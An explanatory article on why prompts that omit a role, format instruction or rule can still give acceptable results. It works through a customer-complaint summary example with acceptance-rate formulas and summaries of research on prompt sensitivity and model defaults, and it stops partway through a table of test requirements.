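# When prompts leave out instructions and the results are still acceptable: why it happens and how to test for it

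## What a prompt can leave out, and what counts as an acceptable result

A large language model is a program that continues the text it receives. That text, supplied by a person or another program, is the prompt. Guides to prompting recommend giving the model a role, describing the output format, stating the rules, and adding background and examples. Many prompts leave out most of these and still lead to results that their users accept. Sometimes the missing information is irrelevant to the task, and sometimes the model does the right thing without being told. In other cases the omission does harm that nobody notices at first.

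The model generates its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one according to those probabilities. Because of this process, called sampling, the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how readily the software picks less likely tokens, but outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 198 graduate-level science questions, 100 times each, at temperature zero. For about 18 percent of the questions, the model was right in most runs but not all. So if two prompts are compared using one output from each, any difference may be partly due to chance.

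Applications usually send the model two blocks of text. The system prompt, which the developer writes and the end user normally never sees, holds the standing instructions. The user prompt holds the current request or material. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026), which tested how models classify messages from economics experiments, put all the instructions in the system prompt and only the message in the user prompt. Instructions can also differ in rank. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that neither developers nor users can override and a larger set of defaults that they can. A person who types a bare request into a chat application may therefore be leaving out instructions that the developer has already included.

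### The parts of a prompt

A prompt feature is a separable part of a prompt. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) counted seven kinds of feature in 2,163 templates from open-source applications. A template is a prompt with blanks that the application fills in.

| Feature | What it contributes | Share of templates |
|---|---|---|
| Task | the core request, as an instruction or question | 86.7% |
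| Context | background and material to work from | 56.2% |
| Output format | type, layout or style of the output | 39.7% |
| Rules | restrictions on the output | 35.7% |
| Role | who or what the model is to act as | 28.4% |
| Workflow | steps to follow | 27.5% |
| Examples | samples of a good output | 19.9% |

The shares add up to 294 percent, so the average template has about three of the seven features. The shares are approximate because a language model did the labelling, and human checkers found 86 percent of its labels correct in a sample. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, calls the task the "directive" and uses "additional information" instead of "context", which has several other meanings in the field. It also says a directive can be implicit. For example, a prompt that gives an English word, its Spanish translation and then a second English word amounts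 to a request for a translation.

Take a company whose managers need short summaries of customer complaints. An employee might write this prompt:

> You are an experienced customer-service analyst. Summarize the customer complaint below for a manager. Write three bullet points. State any refund that the company has promised.
>
> [text of the complaint]

It has a role, a task, a format, a rule and some context (the complaint). It already lacks a workflow and examples. An omission, which researchers also call an ablation, removes one feature and leaves the rest of the prompt as it was:

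| Removed | Remaining prompt, followed by the complaint |
|---|---|
| Role | Summarize the customer complaint below for a manager. Write three bullet points. State any refund that the company has promised. |
| Format | You are an experienced customer-service analyst. Summarize the customer complaint below for a manager. State any refund that the company has promised. |
| Rule | You are an experienced customer-service analyst. Summarize the customer complaint below for a manager. Write three bullet points. |

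### Changed, worse, unacceptable

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid, that an agent promised over the phone to refund the $45 price, and that no money has come after two weeks. With the full prompt, one bullet might read "An agent promised a $45 refund, which has not arrived." Without the role, it might read "Staff agreed to return the purchase price of $45; the customer is still waiting." The manager learns the same thing from either version, though the wording is almost entirely different. Without the rule, the bullet might become "The customer wants the $45 back and has waited two weeks." That is accurate and reads well, but the manager will think the company can still turn down a refund that an agent has already granted.

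Researchers measure whether an output changes, whether it gets worse on some scale, and whether it stops being acceptable, and they often call all three "sensitivity". These are separate questions, so a result on one does not answer the others.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example of measuring only whether answers change. The prompt posed an arithmetic problem about workers assembling a puzzle. The researchers removed one component at a time, sampled five answers, and calculated the flip rate, the share that differed from the original answer. Removing the instruction to convert the units of the final answer flipped all five. Four of the new answers were 60 instead of 1, most likely because they gave the same length of time in minutes rather than hours. Removing the size of the puzzle and the speed of the workers flipped only one answer in five, even though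 the model had nothing left to calculate from. It gave small, generic numbers of hours, which happened to match the original answer four times out of five. The flip rate was therefore higher for answers that were mostly equivalent to the original than for answers that had no basis.

A measure of consistency has the same blind spot. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, gave models several versions of each question and computed the share of versions that led to the most common answer:

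$$C_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i}$$

Here $n_i(y)$ is the number of times answer $y$ appeared for question $i$, and $N_i$ is the number of versions. The average was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for questions about opinions and values. This measure makes sense for opinions, since there is no right answer and the aim was to learn whether a model's apparent views stay the same across versions. It is nearly irrelevant for a complaint summary, because a model that left out the refund every time would score a perfect 1.

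Quality scores come closer to what a user cares about, but they can hide the loss of a detail the user needs. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had one model grade another's outputs from 1 to 100 across 12,000 instructions, each worded 11 ways. The grade is a weighted sum of accuracy (0.30), relevance (0.25), completeness (0.20), clarity (0.15) and practical value (0.10). Suppose a complaint summary scores 90 on every criterion. If it leaves out the refund and its completeness falls to 60, the total drops by 0.20 × 30, or 6 points, to 84. If it keeps the refund but is so clumsy that its clarity falls to 50, the total drops by 0.15 × 40, also 6 points. Both versions score 84, even though a manager could still work with the clumsy one.

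Judging acceptability requires a pass-or-fail standard, and a badly designed one can mark acceptable answers as failures. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma-2 on a set of multiple-choice science questions with 12 prompt templates. When they scored the model by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When they used an LLM judge, a second model that checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Nearly all of the apparent sensitivity to the prompt therefore came from the scoring method. Some sensitivity was real, however, because when human annotators checked answers to 300 questions from six test sets, they found that for 27 percent of the questions some templates led to right answers and others to wrong ones.

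### Requirements and acceptance rates

A requirement is a checkable property that the user wants the output to have, whether or not the prompt states it. The manager's requirements might be that the summary gets the facts right, fits in three bullet points and mentions any promised refund. If the refund rule is deleted from the prompt, mentioning a promised refund is still a requirement, because the manager still wants it.

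An underspecified prompt omits a requirement that matters. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt underspecified when it allows several behaviors that are inconsistent with one another. Its example is a travel-advice application whose prompt covers the task, the tone and a ban on handling bookings, but not visas or weather. If a user asks for a week in China in July, an itinerary that mentions the visa rules and one that omits them both comply with the prompt, but the second could leave the traveler without a visa they need. The visa reminder is also a conditional requirement, because it applies only to foreign trips. Other researchers use "underspecified" more narrowly, for prompts that barely describe the task, such as a text followed by the single word "Sentiment". Under the definition of Yang and colleagues, a one-line prompt can be complete if its user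 needs nothing more, and a prompt several pages long can still be underspecified.

The acceptance rate is the share of outputs that meet a standard fixed before the test. The omission effect is then a subtraction:

$$\text{omission effect} = \text{acceptance rate with the feature} - \text{acceptance rate without it}$$

A positive omission effect means that the feature helped, and a negative one means that the prompt does better without it. Suppose the company runs its full prompt on 100 complaints, 20 of which involve a promised refund. It gets 95 acceptable summaries, including all 20 for the refund cases. Without the role, it gets 94, an omission effect of one percentage point, which sampling alone could easily produce. Without the rule, half of the refund summaries leave out the refund, and the count falls to 85. The omission effect is 10 points over all complaints, but 50 points among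 those to which the rule applies. It would have been zero in a batch with no refund cases.

### Leaving out is not rewording

Çelebi and Penczynski use the term "surface variation" for changes in formatting, framing or wording that keep the information in the prompt the same. Replacing "Write three bullet points" with "Use 3 bullets" is a surface variation, while deleting the instruction is an omission. Most research on "prompt sensitivity" is about changes other than omission.

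In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only surface features of prompts, such as separators, spacing and capitalization. Accuracy moved by up to 76 percentage points on LLaMA-2-13B, an early open model. The median gap between the best and worst formats they tried was 7.5 points.

Later studies mostly kept to the same kind of change, and some exclude harmful omissions by definition. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) includes a change only if it does not alter the correct answer or remove information needed to reach it. The paper also sorts eleven earlier studies and tools by the kind of change each one made, with columns for words, layout, instructions, paraphrases and task-specific edits, but none for removing a requirement.

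Models have become less sensitive to surface changes in prompts since 2023, but these changes can still affect results. Across six multiple-choice tests, Romanou and colleagues found that the most damaging word-level change, such as typos or merged words, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The most damaging paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points and that of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by 5.7. Çelebi and Penczynski tested the newer GPT 5.4 on classification tasks and found that surface variation had no significant effect.

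These figures provide little evidence about omissions. A model that copes with a typo in the refund rule still has the rule in its prompt. If the rule is missing, the outcome depends on how the model handles refunds by default, and stability under rewording is no evidence about that. Similarly, a model whose score changes when someone moves a colon may score just as well without its assigned role.

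### One good answer, or thousands

How much an omission matters also depends on how often the prompt will run and who reads the results. Yang and colleagues note that an end user's prompt is typically a one-off and succeeds if the conversation produces one satisfactory response. A developer's prompt, however, has to work on inputs the developer has never seen.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives two measures that fit these situations. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is called pass@k, and the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed is called pass^k. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

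$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If each of three independent attempts has a 75 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@k) is about 98 percent, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^k) is about 42 percent. In the agent tests that Princeton researchers track, the gap between the two measures is substantial for every model. An employee who summarizes one complaint and can try again has close to a 98 percent chance of getting an acceptable summary. A company that sends 10,000 summaries a month straight to its managers can't retry the bad ones, so even a 98 percent acceptance rate leaves 200 bad summaries a month.

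The independence assumption may not hold when a prompt leaves out an instruction. Suppose the prompt without the refund rule has a 75 percent success rate because it always works on complaints that involve no refund, which are three-quarters of the total, and always fails on the rest. Then all three attempts at a refund complaint will fail, so trying again doesn't help. The one-off standard also assumes that the user can recognize a good answer. An employee who has read the complaint will see that the refund is missing, but a manager who asked for the summary to avoid reading the complaint won't.

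Developers often need output that works for software as well as for people. Mao and colleagues observe that people in a live chat care mainly about whether the response is relevant and correct, while applications often also depend on its structure because other code has to process it. For example, a fourth bullet point would hardly bother a manager but could break a form with three fields.

Whether an omission appears to do harm can depend on the standard for an acceptable result. Meincke and colleagues deleted the line that told the models how to format their answers to the science questions. When a question counted as passed only if all 100 runs were right, the deletion lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 percentage points and that of the smaller GPT-4o mini by 12.1. When 51 right answers out of 100 were enough, GPT-4o scored 1.5 points lower without the line and GPT-4o mini scored 1.5 points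 higher, and neither difference was statistically significant. The strict standard suits work in which no error is tolerable, and the lenient one suits a user who runs the prompt several times and keeps the most common answer.

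## Why an omission can do no harm: irrelevant features and model defaults

A prompt for a complaint summary may not specify the summary's format, length or tone, or whether it should mention a refund. The model then makes these choices, and the result can be acceptable for either of two reasons. The user may not care which option the model picks, in which case the omitted feature has low relevance. Or the model's default, which is what it does about a feature when the prompt doesn't specify it, may match what the user wants.

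### Relevance and default in one formula

Suppose the employee deletes "Write three bullet points" from the complaint prompt. Let $q_k$ be the probability that the model then writes the summary in format $k$, and let $a_k$ be the rate at which the manager accepts summaries in that format. The acceptance rate without the instruction is

$$A_{\text{without}} = \sum_k q_k\,a_k$$

If the instruction asks for format $r$ and the model complies, the acceptance rate with the instruction is simply $a_r$. The omission effect is the difference:

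$$\text{omission effect} = a_r - \sum_k q_k\,a_k$$

Say that the model, left to itself, writes bullets 70 percent of the time and prose 30 percent of the time. The manager accepts 95 percent of the bulleted summaries but only 60 percent of the prose ones, which take longer to scan. Then

$$A_{\text{without}} = 0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.845$$

and the omission effect is 0.95 − 0.845 = 0.105. The company loses between ten and eleven acceptable summaries in every hundred.

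Because the probabilities $q_k$ add up to 1, the effect can also take this form:

$$\text{omission effect} = \sum_{k \ne r} q_k\,(a_r - a_k)$$

Each term multiplies how often the model departs from the requested option by the loss that departure causes. With two options there is only one term, here 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, so the effect is zero only if the model never departs from the request or if departing causes no loss.

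| Case | Share of bullets | Bullets accepted | Prose accepted | Acceptance without the instruction | Omission effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.845 | 0.105 |
| Manager is equally happy with prose | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0 |
| Model always writes bullets | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.950 | 0 |
| Both are nearly true | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.940 | 0.010 |

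The last row is probably the most common case in practice. When the model usually picks the right format and the user only mildly prefers it, omitting the format instruction makes one more summary in a hundred unacceptable, and few users would notice. The refund rule is at the other extreme, with a 50-point effect among refund cases, because the manager rejects every summary that leaves out a promised refund.

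A test cannot distinguish the two zero rows by their acceptance rates, but one is more likely to change if the model is replaced. If the manager is happy with prose, switching to a model that tends to write prose makes no difference. If the manager dislikes prose and the old model just happened to write bullets, the same switch could make up to 35 more summaries in a hundred unacceptable.

With three or more options, gains and losses can also cancel. Suppose the manager accepts 90 percent of bulleted summaries, 80 percent of prose summaries, and every table. A prompt that asks for bullets then reaches 90 percent acceptance. Without that instruction, a model that writes bullets 60 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly between tables and prose also reaches 90 percent. If it wrote more tables, the prompt would do better without the instruction.

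### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if the model always follows the instruction when the prompt includes it. If the model wrote bullets only 90 percent of the time when told to, and prose otherwise, acceptance with the instruction would be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915, and the omission effect would shrink to 0.07.

It also assumes that the instruction changes only the format. A limit of three bullets might lead the model to drop a fact that doesn't fit. If that lowered acceptance of the requested bullets to 84 percent, while bullets written unasked stayed at 95 percent, the instruction would do slight harm, with an effect of 0.84 − 0.845, or −0.005.

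A less obvious assumption is that the acceptance rate for each format is the same for every complaint. Suppose half the complaints are simple and half are complicated, and the manager accepts 95 percent of prose summaries for simple complaints and 25 percent for complicated ones, an average of 60 percent. If the model writes prose for 60 percent of the simple complaints and none of the complicated ones, the overall share of prose is still 30 percent, but every summary has a 95 percent chance of acceptance. The omission effect is zero, although the formula gives 0.105 when applied to the averages. A default that adapts to the input can therefore be much better than its overall frequencies suggest. Applying the formula separately to each kind of input corrects the error.

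### Where a matching default comes from

The rest of the prompt already contains some of the information that an instruction would supply. "Summarize" implies that the output should be shorter than the complaint, and "for a manager" makes a letter of apology to the customer unlikely. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lets such cues override its lowest-ranking instructions, the guidelines, even if nobody explicitly cancels them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

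Other defaults come from pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. That text follows many conventions, such as listing a recipe's ingredients before its steps or opening a business letter with a greeting. The model tends to reproduce these conventions when a prompt resembles the start of such a document. But the likely continuation of a question is not always an answer, because a question in a document may be followed by another question.

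Developers then train the model further on requests paired with suitable responses, which is called instruction tuning. In preference training, people or other models compare responses, and the model learns to produce the preferred kind more often. The resulting defaults reflect what the developer and its raters considered a good response to a typical request, so they will suit a user whose needs are typical.

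This training can make a previously useful instruction unnecessary. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that the company used to advise its models to show their work before answering hard problems that involve calculation. Its current models learn to do so through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. In the formula, the share of outputs that show their work has risen toward 1, so the advice can increase it less.

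### What developers say their defaults are

Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a model should write in Markdown, which marks headings, lists and bold type with characters such as # and *, and use LaTeX for mathematics, unless otherwise specified. On length, it should balance being thorough and producing something the user can use at once, such as a complete email, against avoiding redundant text. In voice conversations, it should be concise and conversational by default. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions the removal of outdated guidance for older models but no change to the formatting default.

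OpenAI writes such defaults down to make its models' behavior more predictable. A user who asks for code may want a detailed explanation or only the code. A model might work out the better choice from general principles each time, but its behavior would be harder to anticipate. OpenAI describes a default as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference.

A model's best guess is limited by the information it receives. According to the Model Spec, a model that another program calls through an API cannot determine whether there is an end user or what that user will see. The model's default Markdown bullets display properly in a chat window, but if the company's software copies them into a plain-text field, the manager sees stray asterisks.

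These documents describe how models are meant to behave. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, partly because training can never cover every situation and partly because a model may generalize from it in unintended ways. The Markdown rule is a good reason to expect Markdown from an OpenAI model, but a developer has to run a particular prompt repeatedly and count the results to learn how often it produces Markdown.

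### Instructions the user never sees

In chat products, some apparent defaults are really instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the web, desktop and mobile apps for its model Claude put a system prompt at the start of every conversation. An earlier wording of the page gave the example of encouraging Claude to always provide code snippets in Markdown. A user who asked for code without specifying a format would have gotten Markdown partly because Anthropic had requested it.

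Hidden instructions can be detailed. Breunig (2026), in *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt*, compared the rules on lists in the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The Fable 5 prompt, which Breunig quotes, allowed lists only when the user asked for them or the content was complex enough to need them. The wording changed in Fable 5.1, and Breunig concludes that prompts have to keep up with changes in both models and products. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a new instruction in the Fable 5.1 prompt to keep responses brief, and to give a high-level summary when someone wants an explanation, unless that person specifically requests depth.

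Suppose the employee tries the same complaint prompt, still without its format instruction, on the same model in a chat app whose system prompt discourages lists. If the share of bulleted summaries falls from 70 to 20 percent, acceptance falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67, and the omission effect rises from 0.105 to 0.28.

A developer who drafts a prompt in a chat app may be relying on instructions in the app's system prompt that will be missing when the finished software uses an API. Anthropic notes that updates to its apps' system prompts do not apply to its API. Even with an API, OpenAI may insert system messages without the developer knowing that they exist or what they contain.

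Reading the published prompts only partly solves the problem, because Anthropic publishes just one version of the core prompt for its current models, which some chats use when web search is off. It does not publish the versions for other chats. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that the published text no longer mentioned, the model described additional instructions on memory, search and file creation. That is the model's own account of its context, but it fits Anthropic's statement that unpublished versions exist.

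### When the model has the answer but does not give it in the right form

The clearest evidence on how a missing instruction changes a model's output comes from text classification, where a model sorts texts into a few categories. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that barely described the task with prompts that spelled it out. They tested six models from Meta's Llama family, using a base version (pretrained only) and an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). Meta released these models in 2023 and 2024, and they are much weaker than current ones.

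The researchers used ten minimal prompts and ten instruction prompts for each of three tasks. In SST2, the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In AG News, it assigns a news item to one of four topics. In MMLU, it answers multiple-choice questions with four options. A typical minimal prompt for SST2 was the review sentence followed by "All in all, the film was". The SST2 instruction prompts asked for the sentiment and named the two permitted labels, and most also told the model to use no others.

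The minimal prompts therefore lacked several features at once and were also worded differently. The experiment compares two families of prompts, so it cannot isolate the effect of omitting any one feature, such as the list of labels.

Pecher and colleagues scored the models in two ways. In the first, the model wrote up to 50 tokens and a program searched the text for exactly one of the permitted labels. In the second, they took the label with the highest next-token probability, however low that probability was. The table gives some of the results as average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across the ten prompts in brackets.

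| Model | Task | Scored by | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | SST2 | written text | 4.1 (3.6) | 72.7 (21.3) |
| Llama 3.1, base | SST2 | label probability | 69.2 (7.3) | 85.4 (4.3) |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | SST2 | written text | 14.2 (15.4) | 91.3 (1.3) |
| Llama 3.1, base | MMLU | label probability | 43.6 (14.4) | 57.0 (0.6) |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | AG News | written text | 8.6 (14.2) | 68.0 (5.2) |
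| Llama 3.2, base | SST2 | label probability | 82.6 (5.1) | 77.6 (11.9) |

The base version of Llama 3.1 scored 4 percent on a task with two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50. With minimal prompts, the models often continued with free text, such as more description of the film, in which the scoring program found no label. If a model finished the sentence with "a delight", a person would know that the review was positive, but the program would count a failure. Llama's score was low because the program needed a label and the model's default almost never supplied one, not because the model misread nearly every review.

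Scoring by label probability removes most of that default's effect, because it compares only the probabilities of the labels. Scored this way, the same model with the same prompts was right 69 percent of the time. Instruction prompts still did better, at 85 percent, so leaving out the instructions affected more than the form of the answer.

With minimal prompts, the base Llama 3.1 was unlikely to produce a label as the next token. It gave "negative" and "positive" a combined probability of about 2.5 percent, compared with about 53 percent with instruction prompts. For every model and task, prompts that gave the labels above-average probability also had higher accuracy than the rest. The correlation between label probability and accuracy was 0.757 for Llama 3.1, but only 0.532 for Llama 3.2 and 0.337 for Llama 2. Accuracy could still be high when the labels had low probability. With minimal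 prompts, Llama 3.2 gave each SST2 label a probability of less than half a percent but reached 82.6 percent accuracy.

### Inside the layers

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each transforming the numbers it receives from the one before. To find out where the missing instruction took effect, Pecher and colleagues used a linear probe for each layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained here to predict the correct answer from the numbers in one layer. The researchers trained each probe on labelled examples and tested it on new ones.

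With minimal prompts, the probes in the middle layers were only slightly less accurate than with prompts that included worked examples. Accuracy peaked around layer 20, then fell steadily to roughly chance by the end. In Llama 2, however, it dropped much earlier, and on MMLU it stayed around chance throughout. Pecher and colleagues conclude that the models could do the task internally and that the problem arose in the last layers, where the model turns what it has computed into a next token.

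This is plausible, though the probes support a somewhat weaker claim. They show that a classifier trained on labelled examples could extract the information, but not that the model was using it to classify anything. After "All in all, the film was", the next token might reasonably be "a", and producing it hardly requires the last layers to keep the sentiment in an easily readable form. Pecher and colleagues attribute the late decline partly to the demands of producing output and only partly to the missing instructions.

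When deciding what to leave out of a prompt, it helps to ask whether the model can get the information elsewhere. When the list of labels was missing, the sentiment was still readable in the middle layers. But if a prompt leaves out the complaint itself, no layer will contain information about the promised refund. The same distinction applies between tasks where a model mainly has to recognize something familiar and tasks where it has to learn a new rule from the prompt.

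### When the fuller prompt did worse

When scored by label probability, some base models did worse with instruction prompts than with minimal ones. This happened with Llama 3.2 and Llama 2 on SST2, and with all three base models on AG News. On AG News, the base Llama 3.2 averaged 43 percent with instruction prompts, compared with 54 percent for even the weaker group of minimal prompts, those that gave the labels below-average probability. Results also varied more from prompt to prompt in these cases, so Pecher and colleagues suspected that particular instruction prompts were causing problems. They also suspected the dataset and the models.

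The formula's assumptions fail here. A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so adding an instruction changes the text it continues but doesn't guarantee that it will comply. Switching to the instruction-tuned versions raised accuracy by about 1 to 15 percentage points for minimal prompts and 6 to 21 for instruction prompts.

Another feature of the prompt can also substitute for the instruction. Adding two examples per category to the minimal AG News prompts raised the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1's score on written text from 8.6 to 78.0 percent, higher than the 68.0 percent it scored with instruction prompts and no examples. Whether an instruction is safe to omit therefore depends partly on what else is in the prompt, and removing two features together may do harm even if removing either one alone does not.

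### Robustness belongs to a model and a task

Robustness is how little a model's acceptance rate on a task changes when the prompt varies. The definition has to name the task because a model can be less robust on one task than on another. In Pecher and colleagues' experiments with instruction prompts and scoring by label probability, the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 had a standard deviation across prompts of 0.7 points on MMLU and 3.7 on AG News.

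The average result for a task can stay stable while individual results change. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis that tested four models, separated the variation in results for individual examples into its sources. On average, 54 percent came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example, meaning that a phrasing that helped with one input hurt with another. On two language-understanding tests, the share was above 70 percent. Suppose two versions of the complaint prompt each fail on 10 complaints out of 100, but on different ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 90 percent, but the outcome of 20 complaints depends on which version the company uses.

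Some characteristics of models do seem to go with lower sensitivity. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined 50 open models on multiple-choice questions and identified four factors that reduced it:

- fine-tuning on example responses
- a larger number of parameters
- a dense architecture, which uses all of the model's parameters for every token, as opposed to a "mixture of experts", which uses only some
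- worked examples in the prompt

They measured the model's score for the correct answer, not its accuracy, and broke that score down into contributions from combinations of words. For two words, the joint contribution is the score with both words present, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither. If those scores were 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the joint contribution would be 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4. In the phrase "green hand", which can mean a beginner, the joint contribution captures the meaning that neither word has alone.

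Qin and colleagues then made a trivial change to the prompt and recalculated the contributions. In one example, the model had to choose which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" moved the contribution of "lay" and "eggs" only from 0.62 to 0.61. But the contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched its answer from dogs to chickens. Their metric divides the size of each change by the average of the two absolute values, which gives about 0.03 for the first change and 2, the maximum, for the second.

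Most of the important contributions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues regard this as hidden unreliability. It may be a sign that the answer is close to changing on some inputs, but a change inside the model that doesn't alter the output doesn't affect the acceptance rate.

Differences in what studies measure may also explain why they disagree about the effect of model size. Qin and colleagues found that larger models are less sensitive. Sadrieh cites an earlier study in which the standard deviation of scores across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2's chat model to 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter version. That study measured scores, which are closer to what a user cares about, but covered far fewer than 50 models. This disagreement is a reason to test whether a bigger model makes an instruction unnecessary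 before relying on it.

### Why a theory of rewording does not cover deletion

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approached the question mathematically. Inside the model, each prompt becomes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Let $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let $P(\mathbf{u})$ and $P(\mathbf{v})$ be the probabilities that the model then gives to a particular next token. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line near one point, gives

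$$\log P(\mathbf{v}) - \log P(\mathbf{u}) \approx \mathbf{g} \cdot (\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{u})$$

The gradient $\mathbf{g}$ measures how steeply the log probability changes as the hidden state moves away from $\mathbf{u}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the approximate change:

$$\left|\log P(\mathbf{v}) - \log P(\mathbf{u})\right| \le \|\mathbf{g}\|\,\|\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{u}\|$$

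If the gradient has length 0.02 and the hidden states are 5 units apart, the log probability can change by at most 0.1, and the probability by a factor of at most about 1.1. If the hidden states are 70 units apart, the log probability can change by at most 1.4, and the probability by a factor of at most about 4.

In Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Liu and Chu found that the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank along the way, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. By contrast, an image classifier they examined drew pictures of the same category closer together through most of its layers. A high bound permits a large change but does not prove that one will happen. An experiment provides stronger evidence: forcing the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer consistently reduced sensitivity.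 All their language models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

The derivation depends on the two prompts being close together, because the straight-line approximation leaves out a remainder that grows with the square of the distance between them. Liu and Chu ignore this remainder because their modifications, such as synonyms, typing errors, changed word order and paraphrases, keep the prompt's meaning. Deleting the refund rule changes the meaning, so their reasoning gives no reason to expect the hidden states to be close or the remainder to be small. The bound also applies to only a single token, whereas the manager's verdict depends on the whole summary.

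Deleting an instruction and rewording it also have different ideal outcomes. Two wordings of the refund rule should lead to equivalent summaries, and any difference in substance is a fault. If the prompt omits the rule, a model that stops mentioning refunds is following its default, which is not a fault.

### Training models to ignore phrasing

Developers can reduce a model's sensitivity to wording by training it on several phrasings of each instruction. Sadrieh found that the phrasings interfere with each other during training. For 57 percent of the parameters, at least two phrasings produced gradients that would adjust the parameter in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients, as standard training does, canceled about a fifth of the total adjustment.

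Sadrieh's solution adapts two techniques for merging separately trained models. Prompt-TIES discards very small adjustments, finds the prevailing direction among the phrasings and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three phrasings produce adjustments of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1, the ordinary average is 0.2. Leaving out the −0.1, which has the opposite sign, gives 0.35. Prompt-DARE drops adjustments at random instead of by size and scales up the rest to compensate.

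When training updated all of a model's parameters, these methods nearly halved the variance in results for individual examples, with little loss of overall accuracy. Existing methods that rewarded the model for producing similar outputs or internal representations across phrasings did not reliably reduce this variance. Adding more phrasings to the training data raised accuracy the most, so a developer may have to choose between higher average accuracy and more consistent results.

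This training helps only indirectly with omitted instructions. A model trained this way should follow the refund rule more consistently however the employee words it, which makes the formula's assumption of compliance safer. But the training varies only the wording of an instruction that is always present, so the model gets no practice in supplying a missing one. Complete insensitivity would also be undesirable, because if adding or deleting the refund rule did not change the summaries, the company would have no way to ask for the refund to be included when the model leaves it out by default.

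## Setting up a test: the acceptance standard and the prompts to compare

An experiment can test whether the complaint prompt works without its role, its format instruction or its refund rule. The tester should decide what counts as an acceptable summary before reading any results, because a missing refund is easy to excuse in a summary that otherwise reads well.

### Listing the requirements

The existing prompt is a natural place to start the list of requirements, but it lacks those that nobody thought to state. Yang and colleagues also brainstormed likely failures and analyzed errors in sample outputs. Of the 60 requirements they settled on for three tasks, 42 percent came from the error analysis, 35 percent from existing prompts and 23 percent from brainstorming. Conditional requirements made up 40 percent of the whole list but only 14 percent of those taken from existing prompts.

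The sample outputs should come from inputs that aren't used in the final test. Otherwise the tester would write requirements to fit certain summaries and then score the same summaries against them. Yang and colleagues looked for errors in one portion of their data and kept half of the data for the test.

Each requirement should cover one thing and have a yes-or-no answer. Yang and colleagues give some examples of bad ones. "The output should be interesting" is subjective, and asking for examples in fewer than 280 characters combines two requirements. They also removed near-duplicates and had people pick out the requirements that mattered. For the complaint summaries, the manager should do the picking, and the list might look like this:

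| Requirement | Source | Applies to | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts match the complaint | likely failure | every complaint | judgment |
| There are exactly three bullet points | existing prompt | every complaint | code |
| Any refund that the company has promised appears | existing prompt | complaints with a promised refund | judgment |
| Any safety hazard appears | error in a sample summary | complaints that describe a hazard | judgment |
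| No payment card number appears | likely failure | complaints that contain one | code |

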